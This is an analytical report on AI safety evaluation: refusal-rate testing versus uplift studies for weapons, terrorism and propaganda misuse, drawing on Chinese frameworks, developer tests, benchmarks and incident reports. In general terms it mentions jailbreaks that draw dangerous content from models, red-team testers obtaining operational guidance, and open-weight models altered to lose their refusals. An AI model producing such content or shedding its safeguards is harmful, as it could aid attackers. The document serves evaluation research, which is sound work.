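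SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025, adding a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the risks listed include losing control over AI systems' knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and over their ability to use it. The framework explains that developers often train models on broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge related to such weapons, according to China Daily.

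Removing documents about weapons from training data has limits, because much of the relevant science also appears in ordinary textbooks and papers. To find out whether the removal made a model less useful to an attacker, developers have to test the model's ability, ideally against what people can do without the model.

Concern about weapons has also spread beyond the cybersecurity committee. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a white paper that discusses the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, apparently the first policy document released directly by the central government to do so explicitly. China had also recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese guidance now treats dangerous ability as a problem, but the pass mark for chatbots is still a refusal rate.

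The Chinese case is weak evidence about whether refusal testing naturally develops into uplift testing, because TC260 designed the quotas mainly to control political and social content and issued its weapons guidance in a different kind of document. The case does show that officials can know about weapons risk, have uplift trials available as examples, and still leave that risk out of the test companies must pass.

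### DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory

DeepSeek's best-known published safety tests mostly measure the content of a model's replies. The company published them in September 2025 with its Nature paper on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It compared R1 with other leading models on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, and tested R1 with jailbreaks. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly comparable to GPT-4o's, and found that adding an external system to screen conversations made R1 considerably safer.

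The screening result has limited relevance to weapons risk because people who download R1 don't have to run the screening system. DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make those plans more practical. The safety tests did not measure this possible uplift.

Shanghai AI Laboratory went further towards measuring models' abilities. It had helped draft TC260-003, and in July 2025 it joined Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, in publishing a framework for managing severe AI risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models, partly with question sets on biology and chemistry. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but could not rule out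 that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The laboratory treated these question-set results as a reason for more detailed study rather than proof of danger, which was the right reading. The assessment tested ability, not uplift, but it shows that an institution involved in writing refusal quotas could also adopt capability thresholds. By then, however, Western developers had been publishing such thresholds for almost two years, and the laboratory was working with an organisation that specialises in AI safety.

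## Would trust-and-safety teams have moved on to uplift by themselves?

Trust-and-safety teams would probably have started comparing a model's answers with web search results even without pressure from governments, AI safety researchers or biosecurity specialists. They are much less likely to have run controlled trials on biological weapons. Nobody knows how long either step would have taken.

Some ways of measuring uplift are much harder than others, so there are three separate questions: whether trust-and-safety teams would have measured it by themselves, how much later they would have done so, and to what standard.

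| Standard | What a team needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with search results | People who can judge the answers | OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4 |
| Compare people with and without the model on written tasks | Participants, a comparison group and graders | RAND's trial |
| Compare people with and without the model in a laboratory | All of that, plus a laboratory, harmless materials and weeks of supervision | Active Site's trial |

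### Weapons rules and terrorism specialists

Trust-and-safety teams already had rules against helping with weapons and worked with people who study terrorists. Heath (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban terrorist use of their products. Nearly all the AI developers or their parent companies have also joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), where technology companies work together against terrorist use of their services.

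Specialists in extremism do ask the question behind uplift studies, which is whether AI gives people information they couldn't otherwise obtain. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, says many discussions have addressed it. But by 2026 he could easily have come across the question in debates about biological weapons.

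Terrorism expertise inside AI companies seems to have led mainly to content rules. Heath found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk in their frameworks for severe risks, although OpenAI mentions terrorists as people who might misuse CBRN capabilities. OpenAI instead tests extremism as a category of disallowed content, which is a refusal test. Similarly, GIFCT's shared database helps companies recognise known terrorist material but can't be used to measure what the material enables anyone to do. Heath runs an AI governance start-up, so he has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but anyone can check his claims about the frameworks against the documents themselves.

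Some trust-and-safety specialists now use the word "uplift". In February 2026 Alice, a trust-and-safety firm for generative AI, tested whether leading models might give uplift to lone attackers seeking CBRN weapons or explosives. Its testers repeatedly obtained operational guidance. Heath mentions no baseline, so the exercise may have been closer to a refusal test than to an uplift study.

### The cost of refusing

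Over-refusal gives a company a commercial reason to find out which answers would help someone cause harm. Suppose a rule blocks 100,000 requests a month, and 20 of them come from people planning harm. The company can't tell whether stopping those 20 justifies turning away 99,980 legitimate requests without estimating how much the answers would help the people planning harm. A trust-and-safety team under pressure to loosen the rule would have good reason to ask for that estimate.

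The cheapest way to estimate uplift is to check whether the information in a model's answer is already available online. xAI applied this reasoning when it allowed answers to restricted requests if the information was easy to find, but it has not reported a trial with human participants. Commercial pressure could therefore be enough to make a team compare answers with search results. That pressure is a weaker reason to pay for a trial, because the company can loosen its least useful rules without one.

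### Experiments on propaganda

Researchers who study online influence were measuring effects on people before anyone published a trial of weapons uplift. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reports that the model excelled at writing short messages on a given theme and could imitate the style of a conspiracy theory. CSET also measured how the model's writing affected people, which a refusal test would not have done.

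CSET also surveyed 1,171 people, who found GPT-3's messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input*. The share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. These results show that the messages could persuade, but not whether GPT-3 wrote better propaganda than a person would have.

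Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each article's topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two topics and, as a control, gave opinions on the other four without reading anything about them.

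| What people read on the topic | Share who agreed with the propagandist's claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, with better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with reading nothing. But a propagandist without GPT-3 can still write propaganda, so real propaganda articles are a fairer baseline. Against them, the uplift is −3.9 points, or a ratio of 0.92. With better prompts and the best article on each topic, the ratio rises to 1.11. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used survey responses to pick the best articles, and a propagandist wouldn't have those responses in advance.

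On this evidence, GPT-3 would have helped a propagandist mainly by saving time and money, which the survey didn't measure. *Generative propaganda* (2025) examines a real state-backed campaign before and after it adopted AI tools. The tools helped its operators publish more articles on a wider range of topics.

The propaganda experiment is the best evidence that people close to trust and safety could have arrived at uplift on their own. Three of its five researchers worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. The team ran its survey more than a year before Gryphon Scientific began working with AI developers and two years before RAND published its trial, so the researchers can't have copied the method from either.

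However, the researchers were academics, not staff at an AI company, and their method does not transfer easily to weapons. A survey on persuasion is quick, and the researchers could tell participants afterwards that the text they had read was propaganda. If a participant in a weapons study learned something dangerous, an explanation afterwards could not undo it.

### What weapons uplift demands

A reviewer can judge a policy violation from one reply, but a team measuring weapons uplift needs a baseline and people who can judge technical answers. It usually also needs a helpful-only model and, for the stronger studies, human participants.

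Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses automated web searches as a low-effort baseline. The non-profit, which helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorist activity online, collected almost 2,500 replies from 27 models, about 90 from each. *Guardrails Under Test* explains that, for each prompt, the testers had software run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person would find in a similar amount of time. They then graded how much the model's reply added to those results.

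Tech Against Terrorism concludes that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating." According to DW, the models fully refused 57% of the requests, while 32% of replies gave usable help beyond the search results. If none of the full refusals helped, about a quarter of the other replies added nothing useful, but an answer rate could still have counted those as failures. The 15% of replies that opened with a refusal and then supplied the content were another problem for refusal tests.

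This is the clearest case of an organisation with a trust-and-safety background moving beyond refusal rates. The organisation funded its own test and built it around terrorism rather than biology. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate, usable answers. But the organisation graded only the text and nobody tried to use the answers, so these counts don't measure how much a real person's chance of success would rise.

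Trust-and-safety teams could also get helpful-only models. Tech Against Terrorism tested two altered open-weight models that had lost most or all of their refusals, and these answered 89% and 100% of requests. A team at a model developer could ask colleagues for a better version, though the company would have to agree to make and protect it.

Companies can also hire the experts they lack. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested using specialist organisations after their 2022 red teaming. That was ordinary testing for harmful replies, so such testing can reveal the need for weapons specialists. AI companies now often work with outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, The Irish Times reports.

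Human trials are the hardest requirement to meet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an uplift study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. If 1% of novices would succeed without a model and 5% with it, a one-sided test would need about 390 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two success rates. At the cost per participant of Active Site's laboratory trial, a study that size would cost almost $10 million. To get that much funding, a trust-and-safety team would need senior managers who already took the risk seriously.

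Those managers may not want to know the answer, because a bad result can delay a release. A poor refusal score is often easier to deal with, since the developer can train the model further and test it again. But a reassuring uplift result is valuable, especially to a company such as Meta that wants to publish a model's weights. Amazon also published an unfavourable result after changing its model. Commercial incentives therefore allow uplift testing but favour small trials, which cost less and often find no significant effect.

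### Learning from incidents

Trust-and-safety teams learn much of what they know from past abuse. They can study cases of the more common kinds of misuse. For example, violent extremists have already used AI for propaganda and operational planning, as Broekaret and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. This works much less well for rare catastrophes. There is no public record of a mass-casualty CBRN attack that AI made possible, so a team that waited for one would have had nothing to study.

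AI companies publish threat reports describing misuse they have found and usually stopped. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using the companies' tools for work including translation, coding and phishing messages, according to VICE's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing*. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding tool in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement about scientists and possible biological weapons extended this reporting to the subject of most uplift studies.

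Such reports naturally raise the question of whether the attackers needed AI, but they don't contain the evidence to answer it, because nobody observes the same attackers working without the model. The cases are also unrepresentative, because a company can report only the misuse it detects and chooses which cases to publish.

Research on cybercrime shows that a few striking cases could be misleading. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that British researchers analysed more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that a lack of technical skill was limiting what criminals could do with AI. The researchers did not see the pattern in Anthropic's extortion case across the wider underground, according to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*. The extortion case and the forum findings could both be accurate, since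 a few capable criminals may gain a great deal from AI while most gain little, and the capable ones may not discuss their methods on forums.

For a 2026 study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions had special units that put commanders' questions to chatbots and managed the accounts. Outside jihadists had trained selected commanders to use the tools. The former members described refusals as manageable, which is a serious problem for any test that treats each refusal as the end of the attempt.

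The interviewees also credited AI with practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But the study is much better evidence that the group used AI than that AI made it more capable. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The factions were gaining experience and receiving outside support at the same time, so former members may have credited AI with improvements that had other causes.

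Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Other known cases suggest a similar priority. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 publicly known plots and attacks in which people got practical help from AI, and links them to more than 70 deaths. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

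A trust-and-safety team that learned from these incidents would therefore probably have started by measuring how much models help with explosives and attack planning. It could have developed a sound method for common attacks and still been slow to apply it to engineered viruses.

### Other routes to uplift testing

Biosecurity researchers could have brought uplift testing to AI without help from trust and safety. This is the most plausible alternative route, and it is close to what happened. RAND ran its trial on public versions of the models, so a research institute did not need a special version from a developer. Biosecurity specialists also had a professional reason to ask what a model added, because they already studied the other obstacles to making a weapon.

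Defence and security agencies have access to weapons knowledge that companies lack. *Guardrails Under Test* describes agreements under which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. An executive order of June 2026 requires US agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities. Agencies working on their own might well have measured uplift, but developers couldn't have learned from their methods if the agencies had kept them secret.

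Regulators are less likely to have invented the test. The EU's code of practice listed human uplift studies in July 2025, 18 months after RAND and OpenAI published theirs, so its drafters were recommending an existing method. Regulators could still spread uplift testing to companies that would not otherwise have tried it.

Social scientists had the right methods long before anyone applied them to weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues note that researchers have for decades run controlled experiments on how people use computers, but almost always on harmless tasks such as writing or medical decisions. Applying these methods to weapons evidently also required someone who was worried about a particular harm and able to study it safely.

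In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues argued that mainstream safety evaluation still neglected uplift. They found that evaluators relied on question sets, outside ratings of models' answers and red teaming, and rarely measured what people could do with a model. Their review lists only nine public uplift evaluations, eight of them from AI developers, including five from Anthropic. One concerns cyberattacks and the rest concern biological, chemical or other CBRN risks, so none covers fraud or ordinary explosives. Four entries give no sample size, and only OpenAI's trial has public data.

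Larger studies came out later in 2026, but the review is strong evidence that uplift testing had not become routine even after developers adopted the idea. It also counts against the view that any competent evaluation team would soon have started testing for uplift.

### Predictions and recorded cases

If trust-and-safety work leads to uplift testing by itself, the historical record should look different from one in which outsiders had to introduce it.

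| | Prediction if teams get there alone | Prediction if they need outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weapons comparisons at developers | Trust-and-safety staff lead them | Outside specialists lead them | Specialists did most of the work, though some trust-and-safety staff tested GPT-4 |
| First harms studied | Common ones, such as fraud and explosives | Rare catastrophes | Academics began with propaganda, developers with CBRN weapons |
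| Organisations that began with refusal rates | They add uplift studies with experience | They wait until someone asks for more | xAI and the Chinese authorities published no uplift trial |
| Terrorism benchmarks | Testers add a comparison with public information | Testers keep counting failed safeguards | Tech Against Terrorism added the comparison in 2026 |

The record of AI developers mostly fits the view that trust-and-safety teams needed outsiders to move them on to uplift testing. Meta and Amazon published uplift studies after signing public commitments, although Meta had tested for weapons risk earlier. xAI knew about uplift testing and still relied on safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal testing leads naturally to uplift testing. The Chinese quotas are weaker evidence because their purpose is mainly political.

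The terrorism benchmarks suggest that trust-and-safety teams would have moved on to uplift by themselves. Heath describes two earlier academic tests: a 2024 study from West Point, the US military academy, with 2,250 requests across five platforms, and XGuard, a 2025 benchmark with 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both. Tech Against Terrorism then asked how much the answers added to what a web search would provide. Specialists in a common harm had therefore gone beyond counting failures, at least when the comparison was easy to make.

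Neither hypothesis explains both the propaganda experiments and xAI's continued reliance on safeguards. A better explanation is that people who know a particular harm well tend to ask what AI adds to it, whichever department or institution they work in. Whether they can test their answer on people depends on how much the test would cost, how dangerous it would be and who would fund it. This would explain why influence researchers ran experiments on people early, while terrorism specialists have so far compared texts.

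### Outside influence and the length of the delay

None of these cases shows what a trust-and-safety team would have done on its own. CSET's researchers received free access to GPT-3 when the public couldn't use it, and a Stanford institute paid for the later propaganda experiment, as Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* reports. Tech Against Terrorism funded its own benchmark, but by then developers, governments and journalists had been arguing about uplift for more than two years. *Guardrails Under Test* even answers the standard objection that the information was already online.

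It is just as hard to tell what the developers would have done without outside influence. Anthropic's first biological tests came before the White House commitments, but the company says it was responding to researchers' warnings. After RAND and OpenAI published their trials in January 2024, every other team could copy them. Companies that did may have needed the example, or may have been about to run similar studies anyway.

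There seems to be no published estimate of how much later trust-and-safety teams would have started measuring uplift on their own. Tech Against Terrorism released its benchmark 30 months after the RAND and OpenAI trials, but that interval is not an estimate of the delay, because the earlier trials may have helped the organisation move faster, or it may have felt less urgency because others were already studying uplift.

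Internal records from 2021 and 2022 would be better evidence. They might show that a trust-and-safety team proposed comparing a model with a search engine, or asked for money to test people with and without the model, before outside specialists became involved. That would strongly support the view that the team could have moved on to measuring uplift by itself. The developers' public accounts of their early weapons testing include no such proposal.
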